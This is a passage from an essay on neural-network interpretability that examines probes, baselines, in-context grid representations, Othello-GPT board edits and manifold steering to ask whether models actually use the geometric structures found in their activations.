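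*Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out a weakness in control tasks. Its prompt-based probe got 74 per cent on random labels, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared, although other tests suggested the opposite. Control tasks rely on the assumption that activations can't contain any information about random labels. But if each word always has the same random label, activations that identify the word also determine its label, so a high score on the control task isn't necessarily due to the probe itself.

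*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to indicate that the activations genuinely encode the property. That is reasonable, but static embeddings could pass the same test. Two further baselines help show where the property comes from. One is an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. Random layers scramble their input but preserve most of the information in it, so a probe can often still recover a good deal. If the probe does as well there as on the trained network, training does not explain its success. The other baseline is a set of static embeddings for the same words. If the probe does equally well on those, the network may have learned the property from word counts, and its later layers may have added nothing.

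A successful probe therefore shows that, on inputs like those tested, a function as simple as the probe can decode the property from the activations better than from the baselines the probe beat. This is evidence at Baker and colleagues' Level 2, and the idle system's circle would also pass every test in this section.

### Structure that the data already contain

Could we build these baselines into the definition of a model? Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, try to do so. Their example is a network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner using a camera. The world is the living room, the input is the camera image, and the candidate world model is the robot's position on a floor plan. Some layer of the network contains this model if a simple function, such as a linear one, recovers the position from the layer's activations. Further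 conditions rule out trivial cases:

- The model is *learned* if no equally simple function recovers it directly from the input.
- It is *emergent* if no equally simple function recovers it from the output. A network whose task is to report a review's sentiment will contain the sentiment somewhere, because the task forces it to.
- It is *causal* if its state determines some varying aspect of the output, such as the robot's direction of travel.

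The first condition excludes more than one might expect. If a network receives only a pendulum's angle over time, a probe may find the pendulum's speed in its activations even if the network has learned nothing, because the difference between two successive angles already gives the speed. Li and colleagues cite a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens that a long enough series of partial measurements is usually enough to reconstruct the whole state of a system. They make a similar point about word co-occurrence, which already contains a rough linear model of geography and much else. They therefore think it would take more work to show that Gurnee and Tegmark's maps count as learned.

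It is not obvious how to apply this condition to a language model. A network receives each word as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the word's place in the vocabulary. A linear function on such lists has separate weights for every word, so it can send the twelve months to any positions. Under a literal reading of the definition, neither the month circle nor any other arrangement of single words is therefore learned. We can repair the definition by requiring the function to work on words it was not fitted to. The Wikipedia embeddings help such a function place a new year, but the lists of zeros with a single 1 do not.

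The difficulty arises because data can "already contain" a structure in two ways. The structure may be in a single input to the network, as with the pendulum, or it may be spread across the whole training corpus, as with the months, where no single sentence contains a circle. Li and colleagues' definition deals with the first case. In the second, the network had to learn the structure, though it could do so by learning the statistics of word pairs.

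They also rightly distinguish *learned* from *causal*. Their example of a causal model is a neuron in a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The neuron tracked whether the review was positive. The network wrote negative text when the researchers held the neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one. We can accept this result without knowing how much of the neuron's information a simple function could have recovered from the words of the review.

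### Origin and use are separate questions

Suppose we copy the twelve month points from the Wikipedia embeddings into two of the systems described earlier. The rotating system turns these points to answer questions, after we adjust it for their slightly uneven spacing. The idle system stores them and answers from its list. The points have the same origin in both, and only one system uses them. Origin can vary in the same way while use stays fixed, which gives four combinations:

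| | The network uses the structure | The network doesn't use it |
|---|---|---|
| **Inherited from word counts** | The rotating system with the Wikipedia points | The idle system with the Wikipedia points |
| **Not inherited from word counts** | A network that learns clock arithmetic from a complete set of sums | A pattern that served an earlier task and that later training has bypassed |

The network in the lower left is trained on every pair of numbers equally often, so pair counts don't show which numbers are neighbours. Such networks still learn Fourier features and compute with them, as Storan and colleagues note when they contrast that work with their own.

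"Inherited" has a narrow sense in this table. The broad sense, training geometry, includes whatever the learning process explains. That covers nearly every structure in a trained network, including those it developed to do its task, so the broad sense doesn't help decide which structures are idle. The narrow sense seems more promising because word embeddings have no later layers that could use a circle. Their circle is a pure by-product, and it is natural to suspect that the circle in a language model is too.

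The embeddings show that a circle can arise without being useful. Before word counts could explain the circle, finding one was a reason to think the network used it. The statistical explanation removes that reason, but it doesn't make use any less likely than it was before we looked. Suppose we thought there was a 30 per cent chance that a certain model answers calendar questions by rotating a circle. If 90 per cent of models that work this way had a visible circle, and only 10 per cent of other models did, finding one would raise the probability to 79 per cent. If text gives a circle to 95 per cent of models of both kinds, finding one leaves the probability at 30 per cent.

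Later layers may come to rely on a circle that the word counts put there, just as engineers may run a railway along a valley cut by a river because it slopes gently. Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that language models learn simple correlations between words before more complex ones, and suggest that models build their later computations on top of these. If so, an inherited structure is available early in training, while later layers are still forming, which might make them more likely to use it. Karkada and colleagues treat their explanation as compatible with the model using the geometry. They write that representations matter because the model "exploits their geometric structure", and cite other researchers' work on arithmetic and line breaks as examples.

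The success of the network can also depend on an inherited match. The months form a ring in the counts because people write about a year that repeats. The rotating system would go wrong if its circle came from a corpus in which someone had swapped "April" and "October" throughout, so an inherited match can meet the condition of success relevance. (Whether the circle is then about the calendar or only about the words is a further question.)

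Finding geometry that was not available in pair counts does not prove that the network uses it, either. The belief states that Shai and colleagues found were not available in pair counts, and an ideal predictor needs the information in them, so we have better reason to expect the network to use them than we have for the month circle. But a network could hold the information in two forms and use only one of them. A probe might then find the triangle even though the predictions depended on the other form.

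We need different experiments to find out where a structure comes from and whether the network uses it. We can test its origin by changing the data, retraining the model and checking whether the structure survives. To test its use, we change the structure inside the trained model and check whether the output changes accordingly. Researchers have found that some information in networks does go unused, but they learned this by erasing the information and observing the output, and they could not have learned it from a theory of word counts.

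## Structure without use, and use without visible structure

Word statistics can explain why a language model arranges the months in a circle, but no corpus contains an arrangement that a researcher has just made up. If we place words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" on a grid at random and convey the grid only through the prompt, any matching structure in the activations must have formed while the model was reading. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* that models often form such a structure and then fail at simple tasks that depend on it.

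### A grid taught in the prompt

The method comes from Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*. They placed 16 common, unrelated words at random on a four-by-four grid, took a random walk between neighbouring squares, and wrote down the word at each stop. They then gave Llama-3.1-8B only this list of words to continue.

Each word's activations were averaged over the latest 50 tokens and plotted on the first two principal components. As the prompt grew, the words moved into a grid that matched the invented one. In a similar test with a ring, "apple" and "orange" were still close together in layer 6 but almost opposite each other by layer 26, matching their positions on the ring.

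To score the match, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between neighbours:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖².

Here hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. Suppose four words form a ring and their activations lie at the corners of a square with side length 1. If ring neighbours are at adjacent corners, the energy is 4, half the total of 8 for all six pairs of words. Swapping the activations of two neighbouring words raises the energy to 6, three quarters of the total.

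The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's continuations became accurate. In a preliminary intervention, changing the activations along the plotted components affected how well the model predicted valid next words. This suggests that the model uses the grid to continue the walk.

A model could instead find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came next. Park and colleagues calculated how accuracy would rise if one or two occurrences of a word were enough for copying to work, and Llama's accuracy matched neither prediction. A copying mechanism that needed many more occurrences might still fit the results.

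### Tasks that need the grid

Lepori and colleagues reproduced the geometry in the open models Gemma 3 (Google's, with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (13 billion). They used grids and lines of 16 or 25 words, and chose the prompt length at which distances between activations best matched distances between words in the invented grid or line. They call a representation "deployable" in a context if it plays a causal role in the model's response there, and "inert" if it does not.

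Their first test differed from Park and colleagues' task in one respect. In one condition, the walk formed the beginning of the model's own reply, so the model could carry on from it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to give the next word in a new reply, after a few formatting tokens. Across 1,000 random arrangements, the models reliably gave a valid next word in the first condition and struggled in the second. The geometry was as good in the second condition, if anything slightly better, so worse geometry can't explain the difference.

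The second test, called adaptive world modelling, adds examples of a rule after the walk. Each example might pair a word with the word two squares below it, and the model then has to apply the rule to a new word. This tests for a general operation, because the same step should work from any square. It also tests reuse, because the grid formed during a different task, predicting the next word of a walk. The open models did poorly on almost every version, with best scores of about 40 per cent on the four-by-four grid.

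Even 40 per cent is not much better than guessing. When the rule was one step down, a model could pick any neighbour it had seen in the walk and be right 33 per cent of the time. The two-step rule has only eight possible pairs on this grid, and the prompt showed six of them. Those six pairs and the question contain 13 of the 16 words, so a model that merely avoided those 13 would choose among the other three and be right a third of the time.

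The models could learn the rules, since some scored over 75 per cent on the same grid when the prompt listed every word's coordinates. But when a word from the walk reappeared in the examples, its activations matched the grid less closely than before, so the structure was weaker where the task required it.

The order of the layers may help explain this. When a transformer processes a token, each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed for the preceding tokens. Lepori and colleagues chose their prompt lengths based on the geometry in the last and third-to-last layers. If the grid is clear only in those layers, most of the layers that might use it have already run. They suggest that making the structure available to earlier layers could partly solve the problem.

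### Whether the prompt or the test is to blame

A model might have a usable grid and still fail for some other reason, just as someone who knows a town well can get lost following confusing directions. Lepori and colleagues took the idea for their first test from Hu and Frank (2024), who argued that a task's extra demands can hide what smaller language models can do.

Several checks count against this reply. Prompts of 1,500 tokens did not help in either task. Three rounds of walks and examples on the same grid should have made it clearer that the examples depended on the walk, but the models still did poorly.

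Lepori and colleagues also gave the second task to four larger models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and GPT-5. Many of these did much better than the open models on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models scored nearly perfectly when they were told the coordinates. Telling the larger models the size of the grid, and that the examples mapped positions to positions, improved their scores but did not make them perfect.

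So the prompt and the model's size account for some of the failures but probably not all. The four larger models date from 2025, so their scores don't show how well the best models of late 2026 would do. Their activations aren't public, so we can't tell whether the models formed a good grid but failed to use it. The Gemini models usually mentioned a grid of the right size when Lepori and colleagues asked them to describe the structure behind a walk, but a description could pass this check even if it put every word in the wrong square.

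Another possibility is that models handle walks and examples by different mechanisms. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 27B walks on a six-by-six grid and measured how straight a path its activations followed from one token to the next. Longer prompts made the paths straighter and the predictions better, with a correlation of 0.87 over five prompt lengths. In tasks that gave the model a few questions with answers, changes in straightness did not correlate with success. Adaptive world modelling combines a walk with a task of this question-and-answer kind, so the mechanism that learns the rule may not use the geometry of the walk.

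If that is right, the model uses the grid for the walk but not for the rule. Lepori and colleagues also did not alter the grid in the activations during these tests, so their evidence that it is inert is indirect. A model could read the grid and still make a mistake at a later step.

### A city learned from directions

Structure that a network learns in training can be just as hard to use in a new situation. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each set of directions gave a starting point, a destination and a series of moves such as "north". The transformers never saw a map of the street network, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

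One model was trained on shortest routes. For new pairs of places, 97 per cent of its routes were the shortest possible. A linear probe identified the current intersection from the model's activations 91 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for an untrained network. Vafa and colleagues then introduced detours by giving each move a 1 per cent chance of being replaced with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. The share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent.

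The training routes averaged just under 40 moves. If the test routes were similar in length, only about a third would have included a detour, so the model seems to have failed on most of those. Another model, trained on random walks through the city, still produced valid routes 97 per cent of the time when each move had a 50 per cent chance of a detour.

Detours test whether the model has learned a general operation, in which going one block north changes its position the same way whether or not the move is part of a sensible route. A second, more direct test used pairs of routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, so that exactly the same continuations are legal for both. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortest-route model scored 0.10 for treating such routes alike and the random-walk model scored 0.50, although a probe could read the random-walk model's location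 99 per cent of the time.

Checking only whether the next move is legal would not have revealed any of this, because every trained model passed that test almost perfectly. Vafa and colleagues illustrate the test's weakness with a version of Connect Four that has 1,000 rows and continues until the board is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random has no information about the board, but its move is legal in more than 99 per cent of positions.

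The probe read the shortest-route model's location on ordinary routes, but after a detour the model may no longer have represented its location correctly. It would then have had no correct location to use, so the probe result does not establish that the model had a good map and did not use it. Running the probe again after each detour would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Orbits without a law of gravity

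A later study tested reuse across tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' positions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

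where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. If the network had learned this law in a reusable form, it should need little further training to predict forces.

Vafa and colleagues trained it further on forces, then ran a program that searches for formulas on its predictions to find the law they followed. They found a different law in each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. A simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

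A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the task might seem unfair. To address this, Vafa and colleagues included two correct forces from each test system in the training data. The network then only had to work out how the force changed with distance. They also repeated the study with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the resulting law was again wrong.

The network probably never learned Newton's law, the structure that Vafa and colleagues were looking for. A planet follows an ellipse, as Kepler discovered before Newton explained why, so a network can predict the planet's position from the shape of its path without computing any force. The result therefore does not show that the network contained the law and failed to use it.

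Other results in the same paper give more support for reuse. A transformer that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello was then trained to predict which player had more pieces. It was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for one that had not learned the game. When Vafa and colleagues trained such models to reconstruct the board, the boards the models got wrong often still had the right set of legal moves. The models had evidently learned a good deal about the board, but mainly what they needed to predict the next move.

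A smaller test of three large language models (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) is weaker evidence. Each model received 10 of the 450 force values for a planet's orbit and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor, but that could well be because the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces.

### Use that the geometry hides

Conversely, a network can rely on information that is barely visible in the geometry of its activations. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to answer two yes-or-no questions about each input. One answer is an easy, linear function of the input and the other is a hard, nonlinear one. The network answers both perfectly on new inputs, and its final step reads both answers from the last hidden layer in the same way. But the easy answer explains over 50 per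 cent of the variation in that layer, and the hard one only about 5 per cent.

A plot of the first few principal components therefore shows two clear groups for the easy answer and little trace of the hard one. Comparisons between networks can mislead in the same way. Networks trained only on hard questions sometimes look more like a network trained on easy questions about the same inputs than like each other.

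Part of the reason is that networks tend to learn easy features first, and the features they learn first tend to take up more of the activity. Training the network on the hard question first made the gap smaller. A network can also compute a nonlinear function in several ways, and mixing them spreads the result over more dimensions.

A probe can still find the hard answer if the researcher knows to look for it. The bias is a danger in exploratory work, where researchers plot the activations to see what a network contains. Lampinen and colleagues point out that interventions don't remove this bias, because researchers usually intervene on features they have already found with such plots.

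Park and colleagues had found a similar mismatch in Llama-3.1-8B. They arranged the days of the week on a ring in a shuffled order and taught the model this order in the prompt. The first two principal components still showed the ordinary week, and the new ring was visible only in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model followed the new order, although anyone who plotted only the first two components would have expected it to follow the old one.

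In an extreme case, the geometry may show nothing recognisable. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Every intermediate result is also encrypted, so a computation can be perfectly systematic even though its states look like noise to anyone without the key.

A toy version, much too simple to be secure, shows how this is possible. It numbers the months from 1 to 12 and stores month m as the remainder when 2ᵐ is divided by 13. The codes from January to December are 2, 4, 8, 3, 6, 12, 11, 9, 5, 10, 7 and 1. Multiplying a month's code by 3 (the code for 4) and taking the remainder after division by 13 gives the code for the month four months later. January gives 2 × 3 = 6, which is the code for May. November gives 7 × 3 = 21, which leaves 8, the code for March.

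If we plotted these codes on a line, the months would be out of order, and the distances between them would not reflect the calendar. But the system still exploits a structural correspondence, because multiplying codes matches moving forward through the year. It even has a manipulable model by the standard set out earlier, since it can apply the operation to any month and then to the result. We would miss this model if we looked only at order and distance on the line. When researchers find no circle in a network, they have ruled out only the kinds of structure that their method can detect.

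Real networks are unlikely to be this hard to interpret. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar practical limits push networks towards simpler formats. They stress that the easy features in their experiments do affect behaviour, so an analysis that finds only those features is incomplete but not wrong.

### Contents that serve many tasks

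Researchers can also start from what activations do instead of how much they vary. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, took this approach with Anthropic's Claude models in July 2026. They looked for patterns of activity that make a model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. For each layer ℓ, they computed

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t,

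which measures how a small change to the activation h_ℓ at token t alters the final layer at the same token or a later one, t′. They averaged over 1,000 prompts, so that a pattern which leads to a word only in one special context would largely drop out. Combining J_ℓ with the model's own output step gives a direction in activation space for each word. Gurnee and colleagues call the points that can be built from a few of these directions the J-space.

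When researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still spoke fluently and understood its input, but it struggled with complex internal reasoning. General damage probably doesn't explain this, because the other abilities survived. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, once "France" is active in the J-space, for example, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. Anthropic adds that these patterns are smaller in magnitude than other representations. Their importance is therefore out of proportion to their size, like that of Lampinen and colleagues' hard feature.

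Gurnee and colleagues can also swap the components for two words in an activation and leave the rest unchanged. If a single swap from France to Japan changes the answers about capital, currency and continent to Tokyo, yen and Asia, the content meets the reuse criterion.

In another experiment, they trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in conversations without interruptions, and removing the new contents from the J-space largely undid the improvement. The model was therefore using something it had learned for one task in another, which Lepori and colleagues' models failed to do with their grids. Part of the reason may be that the J-space works mainly in the middle layers, so later layers can read it, whereas Lepori and colleagues measured their grids close to the output.

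The method finds only contents that correspond to single tokens, though extensions can handle some longer phrases. It also selects patterns for their influence on which words the model outputs, so effects on the model's reports are expected, and effects on its reasoning and behaviour are more informative. The model could also use its activation for "France" to answer all three questions without using that activation's position relative to those for Spain and Germany.

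## Interventions: showing that a structure affects behaviour

Replacing a model's activation for "France" with its activation for "Japan" can show that the model uses these activations, but not that it uses their positions relative to others. To test whether a network uses a structure, researchers have to change an activation's position and predict from the new position how the output will change.

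### States and positions

As the lookup system showed, replacing one month's point with another's can't rule out that the network uses a list with one entry per point. An edit is more informative if it produces a point that such a list wouldn't include.

One such edit moves an activation to a position between the points for two months. If later processing uses the ring structure, a position a third of the way from March to April should produce an output mostly like March's, slightly like April's, and not at all like October's.

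Another edit applies the same displacement to different points. Suppose a network gets from countries to their capitals by adding a fixed vector **v**, so that the activation for Poland plus **v** is roughly the activation for Warsaw. We can calculate **v** from Poland and Warsaw and add it to the activation for China. If the model then answers "Beijing", the difference between two activations has a predictable effect of its own, because we did not use China to calculate **v**. A list of capitals would give us no reason to expect this. If **v** worked for some countries and failed for others, we could claim only that the model uses the relation in part.

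### What Harding and Yetman require

Two philosophers have set out what an experiment must show before we can say that a language model represents something. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, divides a network at some layer into an upstream part, which turns an input into an activation, and a downstream part, which turns the activation into an output. Her candidate for the vehicle is the whole set of activations that the network produces on the inputs of a task. These activations represent a property, such as a word's part of speech, if they meet three criteria:

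- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the network uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

The third criterion is meant to let us explain a network's mistakes as well as its successes. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model from Google, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and that a researcher blames this on the model mistaking "waltzes" for a verb. On her account, the activation leads the downstream part of the network to process the word as if it had a property it lacks. One test would be to edit the activation so that it encodes "noun" instead, and see whether BERT then accepts the sentence.

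A single activation can carry information about many properties, so an edit aimed at one property might change behaviour by altering another. Harding therefore adds a control condition that probes for the other properties should give roughly the same predictions after the edit as before.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are jointly sufficient for representation, but does not claim that they are all necessary. A state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a mechanistic role in that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in the circumstances don't disrupt it. A state plays a mechanistic role if it is one of the causes in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. If a simple enough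 probe succeeds, that is evidence for the first two conditions, and an intervention can test the other two.

The two accounts differ in ways that affect which experiments count. Harding defines representation relative to a task, whereas Yetman thinks having a map of Toronto should help explain someone's journey between any two places in the city. Yetman also leaves out misrepresentation, and objects to Shea's tying representation to success, because a traveller who always holds the map with its compass rose the wrong way round will reliably get lost but still has a map. One can reply that this traveller has a map but doesn't exploit its correspondence with the city, since a more accurate map wouldn't help.

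Neither Harding's nor Yetman's account of representation requires a structural correspondence. A single neuron that tracks whether a review is positive could meet all of their conditions without being related in any interesting way to other neurons. An experiment can therefore show that a network represents something by either standard without showing whether the network uses a structural correspondence.

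A negative result is also hard to interpret, because networks are often redundant. An edit that has no effect may have removed only one of two sufficient causes. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down because of a grease fire and a lightning strike at the same time. Either would have been enough, so preventing one would not have saved the house.

### A board game learned from lists of moves

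The best-known intervention on a network's supposed model of the world involves Othello, a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. A player places a disc to enclose a line of one or more of the opponent's discs between it and another of their own, then flips the enclosed discs to their own colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned to predict the next move from lists of moves such as "A4, E6, B3", without being given the rules or any description of the board.

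Most later work uses a version with eight layers, a 512-dimensional activation space and a vocabulary of 60 moves. Its training games consisted of random legal moves, so training did not favour good play. According to Yetman, at its best the network predicted legal moves 99.99 per cent of the time. Another copy, trained without a quarter of the possible games, still reached 99.98 per cent on a test that included them.

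Yetman takes this as strong evidence against a lookup table. It rules out a table of whole games, but a set of local rules, each covering a few squares, could also handle the missing games, because the same small patterns occur in many games.

The first probes for the board classified each square as black, white or empty, and they succeeded only if they were nonlinear. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda and colleagues instead labelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty" from the perspective of the player about to move, and linear probes then worked. The change of labels matters because a black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, so a linear probe for "black" has to combine the state of the square with whose turn it is. The network predicts moves for both players, and it can use the same rule for each if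 it stores whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent.

Nanda and colleagues then used these directions to edit the board, adding a vector to the activations at each layer to flip one square from "yours" to "mine" or the reverse. Suppose C4 is mine, D4 is yours and E4 is empty. I can play E4, because that would enclose D4. Flipping D4 to "mine" leaves nothing to enclose in that row, so E4 should stop being a legal move unless another line allows it. Yetman reports that the network's predicted moves became consistent with the altered board, although the list of moves in the input had not changed.

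This result meets Yetman's conditions and is a good example of misrepresentation in Harding's sense. The network's activations now encode a different board from the one its input implies, and its moves fit that incorrect board.

Later layers also combine the squares in a way that reflects their arrangement in lines, since the effect of flipping D4 depends on what is at C4 and E4. But the lines could be stored only in the weights that combine the squares, with the directions for neighbouring squares at any angle to each other in activation space. The case would then resemble Artiga's bees, whose success depends on a connection in the brain that nothing else in the brain reads. I think Othello-GPT is strong evidence that the network uses a set of states together, but weaker evidence that it uses their geometry.

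Another common interpretation is that the network has no model of the board and only runs many local rules, such as "if someone has just played A4 and B4 is occupied, then C4 is now legal". The experiment counts against the version in which these rules go straight from the moves to the predictions, because editing the board states would then have no effect. It is compatible with a version in which some rules write the state of each square into the activations and others read those states to find legal moves. This second version describes a way to have a model more than it denies that there is one, but it implies that the model might fail in unusual positions where the rules don't hold.

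Yetman answers a similar worry about heuristics by saying that robustness is always relative to a range of situations. Rules that work in ordinary games are good enough to explain how the network finds legal moves in those games, but their failure elsewhere matters if we want to know whether it understands Othello more generally. The network's reliance on the board state also varies within a game. Towards the end, when almost every empty square is a legal move, it often computes its next move before it has computed the board state.

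Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2. They report up to 99 per cent accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without supervision, and found that the models had learned similar features. This makes it less likely that the match is a quirk of one network. But a match, even in many models, is evidence that they contain information about the board, not that they use it.

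### Steering along a curve

Steering is an intervention meant to push a network's output towards a chosen result. The usual way is to move an activation h₀ towards a target h₁ in a straight line, so that the activation at stage t, from 0 to 1, is

(1 − t)h₀ + t h₁.

If the relevant activations lie on a circle, the straight line between two of them cuts across the inside. Suppose the seven weekdays are evenly spaced around a flat circle of radius 1. Halfway along the line from Monday to Thursday, the activation is only 0.22 from the centre and at least 0.8 from every day. Halfway along the arc, it is between Tuesday and Wednesday, 0.45 from each.

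Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested whether the route affects the output. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded its activation for the last token in layer 28 of 32. They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They call this curve the activation manifold.

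They then did the same for the outputs. For each question, the model assigns a probability to each day and to everything else. Averaging these probabilities over questions with the same correct answer gives seven distributions, one for each day. The behaviour manifold is a curve through the square roots of their values. Square roots are used because they make ordinary distance between points agree with a standard distance between distributions. This curve is also a loop in calendar order. When the correct answer is Friday, most of the probability goes to Friday and much of the rest to Thursday and Saturday.

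To measure how far steering takes the model from its usual outputs, Wurgaft and colleagues divided each route into 50 points. At each point they compared the resulting distribution p with the nearest distribution q on the behaviour manifold, using

−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ),

which is 0 when the two are identical, and added up the 50 values. They repeated the study with months, letters of the alphabet and ages from 10 to 100. In each pair of figures below, the first is for the curve and the second for the straight line.

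| Task | Correlation of distances between activations with distances along the behaviour manifold | Total departure from usual outputs | Fit to the path recovered from outputs (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

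Steering along the curve moved the probability smoothly through the days in order. Steering along the straight line made the probability jump between days that are not neighbours, and near the midpoint an unrelated word sometimes became more likely than any day. On average, the straight line took the outputs 2.8 times as far from the behaviour manifold as the curve did.

The last column comes from the reverse procedure. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the behaviour manifold and searched by computer for activations that would produce those outputs. The search started from a straight line, but the path it found bent towards the activation manifold. This result is harder to dismiss than the first, because the search aimed only to match the outputs. The match was clearly imperfect, though, especially for ages.

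The orderly sequence of days is less surprising than it looks, because Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the curve to pass exactly through the average activation for each day. An activation moved along the curve from Monday to Thursday therefore passes through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, where even a lookup table would output "Tuesday" and "Wednesday". The outputs between the averages are the informative ones, but there a curve fitted through seven distributions also defines which outputs count as usual, so we know less about what the model would naturally do.

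The comparison between the curve and the straight line also varied how much of the activation was replaced. Steering along the curve changed only the 64 leading principal components of the prompt's own activation, whereas steering along the line replaced the whole activation, so some of the damage may come from losing the other components. The damage was modest for weekdays anyway. The total of 0.93 over 50 points averages about 0.019 per point, which is the distance between a 50:50 split and a 69:31 split.

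Wurgaft and colleagues extended the method to Park and colleagues' invented word grids, using a five-by-five grid and a nine-by-nine cylinder, and fitted a surface instead of a curve. Moving an activation up or down the surface changed the model's predicted vertical position in the walk but hardly affected its horizontal position, and moving it sideways had the opposite effect. The averages can't explain everything here, because each of the surface's two coordinates controlled a different aspect of the output. The result also fits Lepori and colleagues' finding that models continue a walk well but can't apply a new rule to the same grid. The late layers use the grid to choose the next word of the walk, and nobody has shown that anything else uses it.

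A final test used a small network that predicts the next video frame of a car trying to get out of a valley. Moving the activations along the curve for the car's position produced frames of the car moving steadily uphill. Moving them along the straight line produced a blurred or ambiguous car, which then jumped to its destination. These frames are good evidence. The reported correlation of 0.99 between the two manifolds isn't good evidence, because Wurgaft and colleagues calculated the "behaviour" in that comparison from the distances between activations, so the two were bound to agree closely.

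### Steering an estimate

*The Shape of Beliefs* had used a similar method on quantities that vary more continuously than weekdays. Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely followed the distribution, so the model had in effect estimated the distribution's mean and spread.

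With the spread fixed at 100, the activations for means from 300 to 700 lay along a smooth curve. Varying the spread instead gave a second curve. Linear probes distinguished the means with an accuracy of 0.87 in the first layer and 0.99 in the last. But a probe that separated means of 300 and 350 worked progressively worse on pairs further along the curve, so there was no single direction for "larger mean".

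The researchers then tried to move the model's estimate from 300 to 500 without changing the spread. They took the average activation for 700, subtracted the average for 300, and added half the difference. The mean rose, but the predicted numbers also became much more spread out. When they followed the curve instead, the spread stayed much closer to 100. The straight-line method here added a vector to the existing activation rather than replacing the activation, so the confounding in Wurgaft and colleagues' comparison can't explain the distorted output.

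This intervention changed the activations in the last layer, after which only a rescaling and the step that turns activations into word probabilities remain. The experiment therefore shows that this final step is sensitive to position on the curve, but it doesn't test whether any earlier layer is.

### Position, order and success

Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that geometry in neural networks is "not merely incidental". The experiments support this in one respect, because moving an activation along the curves changed the output in ways predictable from its position. This is evidence of causal sensitivity, at least in the last few layers.

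Showing that a structure affects behaviour does not establish its success relevance. Suppose we swapped Tuesday and Saturday on the weekday circle and adjusted the later layers so that each point still led to its own day. If the seven points stayed well apart, the model's first choice would be right as often as before, and only the distribution of the remaining probability would change. When the answer was Tuesday, the most likely mistakes would be Friday and Sunday instead of Monday and Wednesday. The order of the circle may therefore affect which mistakes are most likely without helping the model find the right day.

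The case for success relevance is stronger for the means. A mean can take exact values that the model has rarely or never processed, and a list can't have an entry for each. If activations for nearby means lie close together and lead to similar predictions, the model can handle a new mean because of where its activation falls among the others. The model would then depend on the order of its states, like the photoreceptor discussed earlier. Nobody has yet tested this by scrambling the curve.

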